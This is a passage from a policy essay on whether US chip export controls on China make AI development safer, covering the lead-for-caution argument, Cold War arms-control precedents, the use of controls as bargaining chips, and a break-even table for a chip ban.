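Supporters of controls reply that a lead makes powerful AI safer, because the leader can slow down without falling behind. In "The Free World Must Prevail," an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety. He thought a tight race would be most dangerous, because each side would abandon caution for fear that the other would get superintelligence first. Sullivan and Feldman make a similar point about World 2, where the United States could hold back its own development until safety work caught up.

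Both sides of this dispute fear a close race, but they disagree about whether controls make it closer. Controls widen the gap in chips, but they may also push China to work harder to close it. China wanted to make its own chips well before 2022, but there is much less evidence about how the controls have affected its leaders' plans for superintelligence.

Supporters also dispute that controls prevent cooperation. In an essay about two possible versions of 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to succeed in safety talks with China if it has defended its lead in compute. The Cold War provides examples for both views. In 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when the Soviet arsenal had largely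 caught up.

Controls could even help bring about an agreement if Washington were willing to trade them for one. The two governments have bargained this way before, when the United States suspended its affiliates rule as part of the truce over rare earths. Washington might lift a limit on Chinese chip imports in exchange for inspections of large data centres or a shared ceiling on training. But this only works if Beijing believes the controls would end once it agreed, and an official who regards any Chinese chip purchase as a threat can't credibly promise that.

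The reply also depends on American laboratories using their lead to work on safety. If they use it to compete with one another instead, the safety benefit disappears, but China still has reasons for alarm.

People who disagree about these questions will often disagree about whether *A* is positive or negative, as well as about its size. Suppose a ban would be worth 120 units if it allowed more time for caution and −40 if it mainly provoked a race. The table shows how the chance of the good outcome changes the break-even probability, with *N* still at 6 and *K* at 10.

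| Chance that the ban buys time for caution | Average *A* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80 | 5% |
| 50% | 40 | 10% |
| 25% | 0 | Never pays |

An official described in the last row would oppose the ban even if certain that AGI was coming. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore not change this official's position, but a reliable account of how the Chinese government has reacted to the controls so far might.
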